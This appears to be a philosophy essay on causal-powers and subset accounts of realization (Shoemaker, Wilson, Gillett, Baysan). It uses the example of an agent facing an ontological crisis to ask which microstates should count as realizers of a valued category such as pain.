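# Causal-powers accounts of realization and the choice of realizers for a valued category

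## What is a realizer, and why does it matter which ones count?

Realization is the relation in which having one property consists in having another, usually lower-level, property or arrangement of parts. For a gas, being hot consists in having molecules that move fast on average. The molecular motion is the realizer, and it is not an earlier event that causes the gas to be hot. Philosophers took the word from the theory of computing. Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, trace it to a 1960 paper by Hilary Putnam, who compared the relation between mind and brain to the relation between an abstract computing machine (a table of states and transitions) and the physical device that runs it.

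### Properties, instances and microstates

A property is a way things can be, and an instance of it is one thing being that way at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the difference with the string "1 1 2", which contains two types of numeral but three tokens. Similarly, when two people have headaches, there are two instances of one property. Each instance of a property could be a physical event even if the instances had no single physical property in common. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that this is the usual situation in psychology and economics. He thought the physical states underlying one psychological kind would very likely form a long list of alternatives that no physical science treats as a kind.

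A microstate is a complete fine-grained configuration of a thing, which for a gas means the position and momentum of every molecule. Indefinitely many microstates of one gas sample have the same mean kinetic energy and so the same temperature, and together they make up that temperature's realizer set. Anyone who knows a microstate can check whether it belongs to the set by computing the mean. But this formula holds only for gases. In a solid, a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating, and temperature is their mean maximal kinetic energy. A vacuum can have a temperature without containing any molecules. Most of the categories that people care about have no formula.

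### Corkscrews and pain

Something is a corkscrew if it can remove corks from bottles, and objects of different materials and designs can do that. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that different lower-level properties can realize the same higher-level property.

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that his colleagues find multiple realization too easily. He counts a steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one as a single realization, because they differ in material but not in the properties that matter for removing corks. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are a more promising example, which *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences* (2020) uses to set out the argument. They do the same job through different causal powers. But if causal powers determine kinds, the two corkscrews belong to different kinds, so there is no single kind with two realizations. If someone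 groups them together anyway, Shapiro thought, the laws true of both will be "numbingly dull", like "corkscrews remove corks".

His argument concerns how many ways there are of being a corkscrew. Someone who only has to sort a drawer into corkscrews and everything else can accept all of it and still put the winged and waiter's models in the same box. But that person still has a problem if the two models share few powers, because the definition of a corkscrew must then rest on those few and may also cover a pair of pliers or a bent nail.

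Shapiro and Thomas Polger later tried to specify how two realizers must differ and how they must be alike. In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), they give four conditions for As and Bs to be multiple realizers of a kind. First, one classification scheme groups them together. Second, another scheme separates them. Third, the features that separate them in the second scheme are among those that group them together in the first. Fourth, the difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind. Digital and analogue watches meet these conditions. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length do not, because that difference is too trivial. An hourglass also fails because, although it measures time, it is not sufficiently "watch-like". Polger and Shapiro admit that it is hard to make "sufficiently" precise. Excluding the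 hourglass requires a judgement about what belongs to the kind, and under their conditions that judgement comes from whichever classification one starts with.

Pain is the contested case, and the one that made multiple realizability famous. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967 under another title), Putnam attacked the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Anyone who holds that theory has to name a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain can be in. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since evolution produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells, but he thought it unlikely. He also rejected defining "the mammalian state or the octopus state" as a single state, which he called *ad hoc*.

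The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers memory as a parallel. Memory depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. The encyclopedia also records growing dissent. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, so that a human and an octopus count as sharing a pain on the loosest resemblance, while any small anatomical difference counts as a different brain state. They argued that the mismatch disappears when both are described at the same grain, or level of detail. This is a good objection to some of the evidence for multiple realizability. It also means that the choice of grain can decide which creatures belong to the category, and the objection provides no basis for making that choice.

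### The functional role view

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, and for decades the standard account of realization followed from that idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Whatever fills this causal role in a creature realizes its pain. In humans it might be the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres used as the stock example in this literature, and in a Martian it might be something made of silicon. Wilson and Craver compare the role to a manager's job and the realizer to the person who holds it.

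On Endicott's definition in *Resolving Arguments by Different Conceptual Traditions of Realization*, a property G realizes a property F if and only if some object has both, F is the property of having some property that occupies causal role R, and G occupies R. Given how F is defined, anything with a property that occupies R must have F.

Functionalists write down the role without circularity by using a technique of Frank Ramsey's that David Lewis adapted in 1972. They join all the generalizations about pain into one sentence, replace each mental term with a variable, and say that there are states which stand in those relations. The result for pain is: there are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to produce *y*, *z*, *w* and wincing or moaning. This definition contains no mental terms, but it still contains "injury" and "wincing", so anyone applying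 it to a bare arrangement of particles must first know which arrangements are injuries and which are winces.

### Causal powers

A second difficulty led philosophers to explain realization in terms of causal powers rather than roles. If pain is only the property of having some state or other that makes one wince, the neural state seems to cause the wincing and pain seems to cause nothing. Gibb, in *The Entailment Problem and the Subset Account of Property Realization*, explains the hoped-for remedy. The realized property has causal powers of its own, so it makes a difference, and the realizer has those same powers among others, so the two do not compete. The subset account, the best-known view of this type, builds on this idea and holds that a microstate realizes a property when the property's powers are among the microstate's own.

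A causal power is a contribution that having a property makes to producing some effect in some circumstances, given the laws of nature. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Jessica Wilson (2024) gives the example of a magnet, whose different properties contribute to different effects. It attracts nearby pins because it is magnetic, and it falls when dropped because it has mass.

Sydney Shoemaker, who worked out the subset account in most detail, divides a property's causal features into two kinds. Forward-looking features concern what its instances help to cause, and backward-looking features concern what can cause its instances. For example, pain has the forward-looking feature of helping to cause wincing and the backward-looking feature of being something injury can cause. Together, the two kinds of feature make up the property's causal profile, according to a definition from Shoemaker's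 2007 book *Physical Realization*, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article of the same title.

Few effects result from one property alone, so Shoemaker needed the notion of a conditional power. His example, which Gibb sets out at length, is being knife-shaped. Shape alone does not enable a thing to cut wood, but shape and steel together do. Being knife-shaped therefore confers the conditional power to cut wood *if made of steel*, and to leave a knife-shaped dent in wax *if made of wood*. A steel knife meets the first condition, so it has the power to cut wood outright, which Shoemaker calls having the power *simpliciter*.

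A conditional power (*p*, *Q*) is the power *p* on condition of having the properties in the set *Q*. (*p*, *Q*) and (*p*′, *Q*′) are the same conditional power exactly when *p* = *p*′ and *Q* = *Q*′. To list everything that being knife-shaped contributes, one would have to go through every combination of other properties a knife-shaped thing could have and write down each power the shape helps to confer in that combination. Nobody will ever write out such a list, so in practice a power profile, the set of powers that one takes to define a category, is a selection from it. For example, the profile of a corkscrew includes the power to draw corks but not the power to scratch a table, although most corkscrews have both.

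Wilson uses talk of powers as shorthand for the causal contributions that a feature makes, or can make, "relative to the same laws of nature". This doesn't commit her to hidden forces. Even a follower of David Hume, who thinks causation is only a matter of regularities, can accept powers in this sense, because saying that a feature has a power means that a certain regularity would hold if the feature occurred in certain circumstances. Comparing the powers of two microstates makes sense only while the laws stay fixed, since under other laws the same arrangement of iron atoms might attract nothing.

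### The sorting problem and four requirements

Suppose an agent wants to reduce pain in the world. Its model of the world used to contain animals and their pains, but it adopts a more detailed and accurate one that contains only microstates, which are complete configurations of particles. The new model has no entry for "pain" or even "animal", so the agent's goal no longer refers to anything in the model it plans with. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. To act on its goal again, the agent must decide which microstates count as ones in which something is in pain. It will ignore octopuses if it counts only states involving human neurology, but it may treat smoke alarms as being in pain if it counts every state that registers damage.

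The agent needs a non-arbitrary test of which microstates count as realizers, so that the answer follows from what it valued all along and is not picked by fiat. Let Ω be the set of all microstates in the new model. A test takes a category and returns a subset of Ω, the realizer set *R*, and it should meet four requirements.

1. It gives a verdict on every microstate in Ω. An agent that compares plans will come across configurations that nobody has classified, and without a verdict on them it has no preference to act on.
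2. It selects one set. If *R* and some rival *R*′ both pass, then something other than the test has to choose between them, and the agent's values will depend on that further choice.
3. It does not vary with mere redescription. If a physicist relabels the microstates one-to-one by a rule *f*, the test applied to the new labels should return *f*(*R*), or else what the agent wants would depend on notation.
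4. It agrees with clear cases. Undisputed examples of the category must fall inside *R* and undisputed non-examples outside it, because otherwise the agent has found a tidy category that is not the one it valued.

No three of these conditions are enough. A test that counted every microstate as a case of pain would cover all of Ω, yield a single set and give the same result under any relabelling, so only the clear cases would rule it out. A list of agreed examples would fit the clear cases but leave almost all of Ω unsorted.

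Redescription is a more serious threat to role-based definitions than it may seem. Putnam modelled organisms as probabilistic automata, machines whose table gives the chance of each next state, and he remarked in passing that everything is such an automaton "under some Description". One system can also realize many automata at once. He did not conclude that stones feel pain, since his hypothesis requires a particular kind of Description and assumes that the physical make-up of the organism's sense organs and motor organs is already settled. A model that contains only microstates does not identify the sense organs, which leaves open which groupings of microstates are the "states" that could fill a role.

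The clear cases have to be ones that all sides accept, such as that a person with a burnt hand is in pain and a lump of granite is not. Putnam wrote that octopuses "certainly feel pain", but a philosopher who identifies pain with a state of the mammalian brain could reject that as evidence. Steel and aluminium corkscrews are both clear cases of corkscrews. A bent nail that can barely pull out a cork is not a clear case, so a test can either count it as a corkscrew or exclude it and still meet the fourth requirement.

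## What does the subset account say, and which microstates does it pick out?

The subset account compares two lists of causal powers, those of a property and those of its supposed realizer. Shoemaker and Wilson each published several versions of it, which differ over what belongs on the lists and whether comparing them is enough.

### Shoemaker's two definitions

In 2001, Shoemaker defined realization so that a property P realizes a property M when the conditional powers M bestows are a subset of those P bestows, meaning that P bestows every power M does. The definition excludes cases where P is a conjunction with M as one of its conjuncts. In *Shoemaker's analysis of realization*, Pineda and Vicente quote this definition along with Shoemaker's addition that if M has more than one possible realizer, its powers are a proper subset of each realizer's, meaning that each realizer also bestows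 powers M does not.

The definition explains why having a realizer is enough for having the realized property, and why very different properties can realize the same one. In *The Subset View of Realization*, Towl imagines a physical property P₁ that bestows six powers, A to F, and a property M whose only powers are E and F. Anything with P₁ has E and F, so it has M. Another physical property that bestowed E, F, G and H would also realize M, although it shares only two powers with P₁.

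Towl's more realistic case is C-fibre firing. It makes people groan and avoid whatever hurt them, as pain does. It can also send current to an electrode, activate the anterior cingulate cortex (a brain region) and make a cell take up a biological tracer. These extra powers are not part of what it is to be in pain, so a creature without C-fibres can still be in pain.

In 2007 Shoemaker replaced the single comparison with two. P realizes M when:

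1. the forward-looking features of M are a subset of the forward-looking features of P, and
2. the backward-looking features of P are a subset of the backward-looking features of M.

The inclusion runs in opposite directions in the two clauses, as colours show. Being scarlet can cause anything that being red can cause, so red's effects are among scarlet's. But scarlet's causes are among red's, because whatever turns a thing scarlet thereby turns it red, while a dye can turn it red without turning it scarlet.

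Pineda and Vicente explain that Shoemaker added the backward-looking clause in response to Richard Boyd, who observed that two substances might have exactly the same effects even though one forms only from A and B and the other only from C and D. A definition based only on effects would treat them as one substance.

### Wilson's conditions

Wilson's first version, from 1999, required every causal power of the higher-level property to be identical with a power of its base property. In *Causal powers, forces, and superdupervenience* (2002), she argued that this condition is either trivially satisfied or trivially false on the usual understandings of what it is to bestow a power. She revised the condition by tying causal powers to the fundamental forces that ground them.

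By 2011, in *Non-Reductive Realization and the Powers-Based Subset Strategy*, Wilson was stating the condition in terms of token powers, where a token power is one thing's possession of a power on a particular occasion. The token powers of a mental state must be a proper subset of the token powers of the brain state that realizes it on that occasion. If Ann's pain and the brain state that realizes it both enable her to wince, then she has one power to wince, not two. Wilson hopes this stops the two states from competing as causes. She argued that the condition is necessary and sufficient for non-reductive realization, in which the realized property is not identical with any physical property.

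Wilson's 2021 book adds a requirement of dependence. Paolini Paoletti (2024), in *Not So Weak Emergence*, quotes the resulting schema, which defines what Wilson calls weak emergence. A particular feature S emerges weakly from another, P, when (i) S depends materially on P at the time S occurs, and (ii) the token powers of S form a "non-empty" proper subset of P's. Clause (i) means that S involves no matter beyond physical matter and that, under the laws of nature, S never occurs without some base and always occurs when any such base does. The word "non-empty" excludes features that have no effects. Wilson regards several rival accounts, including those based on functional roles and on mechanisms, as different ways of meeting this schema.

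Shoemaker and Wilson also want different things from the subset relation. Shoemaker thinks a property is just a collection of causal powers, and he hopes the subset relation will explain how the physical makes the mental real. Wilson doesn't need that theory of properties. An agent that has lost its category of pain needs less than either philosopher wanted, since it only has to know which microstates count as pain.

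### A membership rule and six microstates

These definitions relate one property to another, whereas the agent has microstates to sort. The gap is easy to close by treating each microstate *x* as a property, the property of being in exactly that configuration. Let Pow(*x*) be the set of powers that this property confers under the actual laws of nature, and let Pow(M) be the power profile of the category M. The realizer set is then:

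R(M) = {*x* : Pow(M) ⊆ Pow(*x*)}

In words, a microstate belongs to the realizer set of M if it has every power in M's profile. Suppose that the category is pain and that a creature's microstate may give it any of these five powers:

- *a*: to pull away from whatever is injuring it
- *b*: to wince or cry out
- *c*: to avoid the same thing in future
- *d*: to send a current to an electrode in its nerves
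- *e*: to take up a tracer into its nerve cells

Here are the verdicts on six microstates for two candidate profiles of pain.

| Microstate | Powers | Profile {a, b} | Profile {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | a, b, c | in | in |
| m2 | a, b, d | in | out |
| m3 | a, b, c, d | in | in |
| m4 | a, c, e | out | out |
| m5 | b, d, e | out | out |
| m6 | a, b, e | in | out |

With the profile {a, b}, the realizer set is m1, m2, m3 and m6. The creatures in m2 and m6 respond differently to an electrode and a tracer, but this makes no difference to whether they are in pain, so they are a simple example of multiple realizability. If the profile also includes *c*, the set shrinks to m1 and m3, because creatures in m2 and m6 pull away and cry out without learning anything. A creature in m4 pulls away and learns but never winces, so it is not in pain under either profile.

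Adding a power to the profile can remove microstates from the set but cannot add any, because the set for any profile is the overlap of the sets for its separate powers. The power *a* alone admits m1, m2, m3, m4 and m6, and *b* alone admits m1, m2, m3, m5 and m6, so {a, b} admits m1, m2, m3 and m6. An empty profile would admit every microstate, since the empty set is a subset of every set, so Wilson's word "non-empty" is needed here too.

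Extra powers never disqualify a microstate. Since m3 has all the powers of m1 and one more, it fits every profile that m1 fits. The rule therefore cannot directly express a category like *harmless*, whose members belong to it because they lack certain powers.

The rule uses "subset" where Wilson uses "proper subset". The difference matters for m1, whose powers are exactly {a, b, c}. If pain's profile is also {a, b, c}, Wilson's condition does not allow m1 to realize pain, because m1 has no additional powers. But a creature in m1 has every power in the profile, so it would be perverse not to count it. Pineda and Vicente raise the same possibility as an objection to Shoemaker. His definition allows something to have pain's powers and no others, so it does not guarantee that every pain has a physical realizer. This matters a good deal to a physicalist, but the agent can ignore it because its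 new model contains only microstates, so anything with pain's powers will be one of them.

Once the agent has a profile and knows what each microstate can do, the rule meets three of the four requirements. It classifies every microstate and returns a single set, and relabelling the microstates doesn't change that set because a new name doesn't change what a microstate can do. Whether the rule agrees with clear cases depends on the profile. Suppose that m2 is the state of a newborn baby with a burnt hand, who pulls away and screams but is too young to learn from it. That is a clear case of pain, but the profile {a, b, c} wrongly excludes it. The subset account takes the profile as given, so it provides no way to choose between {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The table also depends on the assumption that the *a* in m1 and the *a* in m6 are the same type of power, although two creatures never share a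 token power.

### Can something have the realizer without the property?

Shoemaker wrote in his 2007 book that a multiply realizable property is necessarily coextensive with the disjunction of its possible realizers. If m1 to m6 are the only microstates, this means that with the profile {a, b}, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in m1, m2, m3 or m6. Brian McLaughlin pointed out in 2009 that Shoemaker's definition in the same book does not have this consequence.

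The backward-looking clause causes the problem. Suppose that pain has the forward-looking features *a* and *b*, and that a burn, a cut or a sting can cause it. A neural state P has the forward-looking features *a*, *b* and *d*, and only a burn can cause it. Both of Shoemaker's clauses hold, so P realizes pain, but P lacks part of pain's causal profile. If being in pain requires having a property with the whole profile, a creature could be in P without being in pain. Pineda and Vicente make the same point by noting that having all the members of a set guarantees having all the members of its subsets, but not those of any larger set. *Causal powers, realization, and mental causation* (2007) also finds that realization in Shoemaker's sense does not guarantee entailment.

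McLaughlin considered an obvious repair: assume that anything with pain's forward-looking features is in pain. If this holds under the actual laws of nature, P guarantees pain wherever those laws hold. Shoemaker wanted a guarantee that holds in every possible world, so he suggested counting the laws as part of the realizer. McLaughlin replied that laws are never causes or effects, so it is hard to see how a property that included them could have a causal profile. He thought the more charitable reading was that P guarantees pain *given* the laws.

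McLaughlin also argued that the definition fails to distinguish realizing something from causing it. Suppose that pain is a non-physical experience with no effects, and that, by a fundamental law, a brain state P* causes it at the very moment P* occurs. Pain's set of forward-looking features is then empty, and the empty set is a subset of the forward-looking features of P*. Anything that causes P* also causes the pain, so the backward-looking features of P* are among pain's. Both clauses of the definition hold, so P* counts as realizing pain, even though the pain is a separate thing that P* causes. The definition still counts P* as a realizer if the pain causes wincing, provided that P* is also sufficient to cause the wincing.

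An agent that used this law to sort microstates would sort them correctly, since pain would be present exactly when P* was. But it would mistake the causes of pain for pain itself, which its new model would leave out.

### Four replies

Pineda and Vicente report that by 2010 Shoemaker himself had dropped the backward-looking clause and returned to defining properties by their forward-looking powers alone. He argued that Boyd's case of the two substances is impossible, because if one breaks down into A and B and the other into C and D, they already differ in a forward-looking power. Pineda and Vicente add that backward-looking features seem redundant anyway, because pain's capacity to be caused by injury is just injury's power to cause pain. The rule R(M) can therefore omit them without losing anything.

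This changes what counts as pain, because the profile no longer includes being caused by injury, which was half of the functionalist's definition. A person whose nerves misfire without any injury will count as being in pain if the misfiring gives them the right powers, which seems correct.

Another reply is the causal theory of properties, which Shoemaker had defended for decades. On this theory, a property has its causal profile essentially, so it confers the same powers in every possible world. In 2007 he insisted that someone could reject the theory and still accept his account of realization. Shoemaker (2011), in *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity*, set out to correct that claim. The causal theory helps with the worry about sufficiency because it implies that a microstate cannot lose its powers and remain the same microstate. It does not help with the worry about causation. As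 McLaughlin noted, a law by which P* produces a non-physical experience would be necessary on this theory, but it would still connect two separate things.

Wilson's account handles causation better. If the experience and P* each had their own power to produce wincing, like two rocks that hit the same window, the experience's token powers would not be a subset of P*'s. An experience with no effects also does not meet the account's condition, because its set of powers is empty.

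On sufficiency, Wilson replies that the supposed counterexamples ignore her dependence condition. McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, takes this condition to mean that P must be sufficient for S under the laws of nature, though S can have other bases, so one token of S may depend on P and another on a different physical feature P*. The condition secures sufficiency by requiring it, so an agent would already need to know whether m6 is sufficient for pain in order to apply it. If the schema is to serve as a test, the comparison of powers has to determine which microstates realize pain.

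Baysan, in *Causal Powers and the Necessity of Realization*, works out what would make that comparison sufficient. Let P have the powers *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and let M have *p*₁ and *p*₂. An explanation of why P guarantees M in every possible world has to go like this:

1. Having P necessitates having *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃.
2. Having *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ necessitates having *p*₁ and *p*₂.
3. Having *p*₁ and *p*₂ necessitates having M.
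4. So having P necessitates having M.

Step 2 is trivially true. Step 1 needs a principle that Baysan labels NT: for every property that has any effects, there is a set of powers that its bearers necessarily have. Step 3 needs the converse, NT\*: for every such property, there is a set of powers such that anything with those powers necessarily has the property. Followers of Hume reject NT because they do not believe in necessary connections of this kind. Baysan concludes that subset theorists who want realization to hold with this strength cannot stay neutral about what properties are, although Wilson had said in 2011 that they could. He grants that his argument doesn't directly target Wilson, since she needs realizers to be sufficient only under the actual laws.

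Like Wilson, the agent needs only weaker versions of both principles, because it plans in a world with one set of laws. Under the weakened NT, a microstate confers the same powers wherever it occurs, and without that Pow(*x*) would not be well defined. Under the weakened NT\*, whatever has pain's powers is in pain, which is a substantial claim about pain. Someone who thinks that a creature could wince, withdraw and learn while feeling nothing will reject it. Wilson answers that differences in how a mental state feels always make some causal difference, so a complete list of its powers captures the feeling too. If she is wrong, the rule will count some creatures as being in pain when they feel nothing. This doubt doesn't arise for corkscrews, because being a corkscrew is only a matter of having certain powers.

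### Conjunctions

Shoemaker's 2001 definition included a proviso about conjunctions, and it is there for a good reason. Take the property of being in pain and weighing seventy kilograms. It brings with it all the powers of pain, together with those of weighing seventy kilograms. By the subset clause alone, this conjunction realizes pain. But nobody's pain consists in their being in pain and weighing seventy kilograms. (McLaughlin denied that conjunctions always keep the powers of their conjuncts, since a struck match that is also wet will not light, but many conjunctions do keep them.)

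In 2007 Shoemaker wanted to allow some exceptions to the ban on conjunctions realizing their conjuncts. Perhaps being red is absorbing all light outside a certain band and reflecting some light within it, and being scarlet is doing this while also absorbing light in part of the band. Scarlet is then a conjunction with red as a conjunct, but Shoemaker still wanted scarlet to realize red. He proposed that a conjunction realizes one of its conjuncts when the other conjunct narrows how the thing can exercise its powers. McLaughlin replied that this undermines the subset clause. If absorbing light in part of the band narrows what a red thing can do, then some red things have a power that no scarlet thing has, so red's powers are not all among scarlet's.

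An outright ban has a different problem, because almost any property can be described as a conjunction. The microstate m1 has the powers *a*, *b* and *c*, so it can be described as the conjunction of a property with the powers *a* and *b* and a property with the power *c*. If pain's profile is {a, b}, then m1 is a conjunction with pain as a conjunct, and the proviso excludes it. The same reasoning excludes m2, m3 and m6, which leaves pain with no realizers. Pineda and Vicente describe a related danger. If a physical property is nothing more than its powers, and some of those powers make up a mental property, then the physical property seems to be built partly out of the mental one, which reverses the order physicalism requires.

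So the proviso needs some fact, beyond the powers themselves, about which properties are really compound. One proposal, which Wilson takes from Baysan, is that conjuncts are more fundamental than conjunctions. Pain then does not depend on the conjunction of pain and weight, so the conjunction fails her dependence condition. She prefers to say that a realizer stands to what it realizes as scarlet stands to red, and to deny that scarlet is a conjunction of red with something else. Both proposals rely on a prior ordering of properties, which a list of powers does not supply.

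An agent that only wants to sort microstates can count conjunctions as realizers. Everyone who is in pain and weighs seventy kilograms is in pain, so counting them does not wrongly add anyone to the realizer set. The proviso against conjunctions matters for saying what pain consists in, but the agent can define R(M) without it.

### Can a realizer fall outside the set?

R(M) might include things that do not have the property M. It would also be wrong if some realizer of M lacked one of M's powers. In *An argument for power inheritance*, Baysan (2016) argues that a realizer cannot lack any of these powers. He derives the inheritance of powers from two assumptions that he considers either plausible or widely held, whereas other philosophers had defended it by pointing to its benefits, chiefly for explaining mental causation.

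One assumption is that if P realizes M, then by the laws of nature every bearer of P also has M. The other concerns what it means for a property to have a power. Baysan writes, "Properties don't cut bread. Their bearers might." A property has a power only in a derived sense, which Baysan defines as all its bearers having that power as a matter of natural law. It isn't enough that all the bearers happen to share the power. Otherwise, if someone destroyed every yellow thing except one mustard bottle, yellowness would acquire the power to squirt mustard.

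The stock example of a realizer of pain is C-fibre stimulation. Pain has the power to make its bearer cry, even if some people never cry from it. By the second assumption, the laws of nature ensure that everything in pain has this power. By the first, they ensure that everything with C-fibre stimulation is in pain. So they ensure that everything with C-fibre stimulation has the power to cry, which means that C-fibre stimulation has that power. The same steps work for every other power of pain and for any other pair of properties related by realization. The powers of M are therefore always a subset of the powers of its realizers, and R(M) contains every microstate that realizes M.

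Paul Noordhof objected that pain can give powers to a robot, but C-fibre stimulation cannot, because the robot has no C-fibres. Baysan answers that the conclusion applies only to things that have C-fibre stimulation, so the robot is not a counterexample.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its assumptions. The easier one to attack is the claim that every bearer of the realizer also bears the realized property. Baysan himself points out that stimulated C-fibres in a Petri dish are not in pain, and neither is the dish. He responds by building background conditions into the realizer, so that only C-fibres in a suitable setting count. Carl Gillett rejects the assumption altogether. He holds that a thing's parts have the realizing properties and the whole has the realized one. Since parts and wholes have different powers, he sees no reason to expect the realized property's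 powers to be among the realizer's.

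## Is the realizer the whole thing, its parts, or the thing with its surroundings?

Gillett's case against the subset account starts from examples such as a diamond, which can scratch glass although none of its carbon atoms can. If the atoms realize the diamond's hardness, then the realizers lack the power that makes the diamond hard, and an agent cannot identify them by comparing powers. His critics reply that he has misidentified the realizer. The dispute bears on whether an agent's realizer set should contain whole objects, collections of parts, or objects together with their surroundings.

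### Flat and dimensioned accounts

Gillett set out his view in two papers, in 2002 and 2003, and used the word "flat" for the accounts he opposed. Endicott, in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, quotes the two conditions that Gillett attributes to them. One property instance realizes another only if:

1. the same individual has both, and
2. the powers that define the realized instance match powers that the realizing instance contributes, though the realizing instance may contribute others too.

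The subset account fits both conditions. So does the functional role view, on which the same object has both the role property and the property that fills the role. Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind who defended such a view, gave the example of a table with a mass of ten kilograms. The table has the powers that come with that mass, while each of its particles has only the much smaller powers that come with its own mass. On a flat account, properties of the particles never realize properties of the table.

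Gillett's own account is "dimensioned" because it lets properties of parts realize properties of the whole. Instances of properties or relations F₁ to Fₙ realize an instance of G in an individual *s* exactly when *s* has the powers that define G, and has them in virtue of powers that F₁ to Fₙ contribute to *s* or to its parts, but not vice versa.

In the diamond, G is hardness and *s* is the stone. F₁ to Fₙ are the bonds and alignments of particular carbon atoms. An atom's bonds enable it to hold its neighbours in place. When an enormous number of atoms do this, the stone keeps its shape under pressure and can scratch glass. So the stone has the powers that define hardness in virtue of its atoms' powers. Neither flat condition holds, because the bonds and alignments belong to the atoms while the hardness belongs to the stone, and the atoms' powers do not match the stone's.

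Kenneth Aizawa, who developed the dimensioned view with Gillett, gives an example simple enough to calculate in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (2022). In a molecule of hydrogen fluoride, the fluorine atom attracts electrons more strongly than the hydrogen atom does. Electrons therefore gather at the fluorine end, which gives the molecule a dipole moment, an imbalance of charge between its ends. In H₂ and O₂, the two atoms attract electrons equally, so neither molecule has a dipole moment. Aizawa counts H₂ and O₂ as two realizations of the property of having no dipole moment, because hydrogen and oxygen atoms attract electrons with different strengths.

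Bond dipoles have directions, so a molecule's dipole moment is the vector sum of its bond dipoles, **d**₁ + … + **d**ₙ. The realizer set for having no dipole moment contains every molecule for which this sum is zero. Anyone who knows a molecule's bond dipoles can check whether it belongs to the set, even though no single bond or atom has the property.

On a flat account, a member of the realizer set for hardness is a property of a whole stone. On the dimensioned account, it is a collection of property instances spread over the stone's atoms. An agent that confused the two might apply the subset account's membership rule to carbon atoms one at a time. No atom would pass, and the agent would wrongly conclude that nothing made of carbon is hard. Looking for the kind of atom that diamonds contain would also fail, since graphite contains the same kind and is soft. To identify hard things correctly,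 the agent has to consider the atoms together with their arrangement.

### Parts that share no powers with the whole

Gillett (2010), in *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization*, argues that the subset account misdescribes how components make up a whole in mechanistic explanations in science. The powers of the parts can differ in kind from the powers of the whole, so the whole's powers need not be a subset of the parts' powers, or even overlap with them. Gillett calls this "the problem of qualitative distinctness" in his subtitle.

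An ion channel is a gate in the membrane of a nerve cell. Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, describe one that lets potassium ions through quickly and blocks other ions. The channel consists of several large proteins. When the electric charge nearby changes, the proteins shift position and together form an opening whose chemistry suits potassium. A single protein can shift too, but it cannot let potassium through, because the opening exists only between the proteins. According to Aizawa and Gillett, the proteins' properties and the channel's property of passing potassium have no powers in common.

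Aizawa and Gillett use this case to answer an argument of Kim's. Kim reasoned that two realizers of a property count as two only if they differ in what they can cause. If the property gets its powers from its realizers, its instances must also differ in what they can cause. The property then does not behave uniformly, so it cannot figure in laws and is no use to science. They reply that this argument depends on the second flat condition. If the parts' powers only need to jointly produce the powers of the whole, then very different parts can produce the same result, as they do in H₂ and O₂.

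The subset account also has an answer to Kim. Two realizers can share all the powers in the profile but differ in powers outside it, as two creatures in pain may respond differently to an electrode. An agent can therefore explain how different microstates belong to one category without adopting the dimensioned account.

### Giving the powers to the whole arrangement

A defender of the subset account can deny that each protein's properties are realizers and still accept everything else Aizawa and Gillett say about the proteins. Shoemaker argued this way in 2007, in a passage that Endicott quotes. He held that a realizer should be sufficient for what it realizes. In his view, no property of one tiny part is sufficient for any property of the whole, but a "microphysical state of affairs" in which many small things have their properties together is sufficient.

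Endicott answers that Gillett can accept the demand for sufficiency. Gillett claimed only that the atoms' properties jointly make a diamond hard, not that one atom does. Gillett's collection and Shoemaker's state of affairs cover the same things once both include all the atoms and their bonds.

The remaining dispute is whether the arrangement also gives the stone a property of its own. Gillett and Endicott use the name COMBO for both the complex of bonded carbon atoms and its structural property of having atoms bonded in that lattice. The stone has this property, but no single atom does. Anything with that lattice can scratch glass, so the structural property comes with the powers of hardness. If this property exists, it meets both flat conditions, and the diamond is no longer a counterexample to flat accounts.

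Gillett gave two reasons for rejecting COMBO. In 2002 he argued that the same problem arises one level down. The diamond has COMBO, but fundamental particles such as quarks have the basic physical properties, so COMBO also needs a dimensioned explanation. Endicott agrees, but points out that this adds the particles to the account without removing COMBO.

In 2007 Gillett argued from simplicity that scientists can explain how an ion channel opens by describing its proteins and their movements, so it "looks almost perversely profligate" to add a further property of the channel, that of consisting of proteins related in this way. Endicott concedes that the neuroscience of a single channel gives no reason to add it. But engineers also build gates that respond to voltage, and a general theory of how such gates carry signals must identify what counts as an open gate in each field, which in a neuron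 is the structure of the open channel.

Simplicity is a weak objection to treating the whole arrangement as one property of the stone if the agent already has a complete list of atoms, bonds and positions. This adds a label to the agent's model but no new object or force, and the membership rule R(M) already applies such a label to every microstate.

Endicott's own proposal combines the two accounts. A structural property G of a system realizes a functional property F *in virtue of* properties P₁ to Pₙ of the system's parts. For the diamond, F is hardness, G is the lattice structure, and P₁ to Pₙ are properties of the carbon atoms. In a computer that can process an argument containing "or", F is that ability, G is the structure of logic gates, and P₁ to Pₙ are properties of the component circuits. The flat part of the proposal specifies what the system must be able to do, and the dimensioned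 part explains how its parts enable it. Endicott notes that Fodor had long accepted both ideas, since he defined mental states by their causes and effects and explained mental abilities by breaking them down into simpler ones.

An agent sorting microstates needs both parts of the proposal. To decide whether a lump is hard, it compares the lump's powers with a profile, as a flat account recommends. But its new model lists atoms and bonds, not the powers of lumps, so the agent has to work out those powers from the parts, as Gillett's examples describe.

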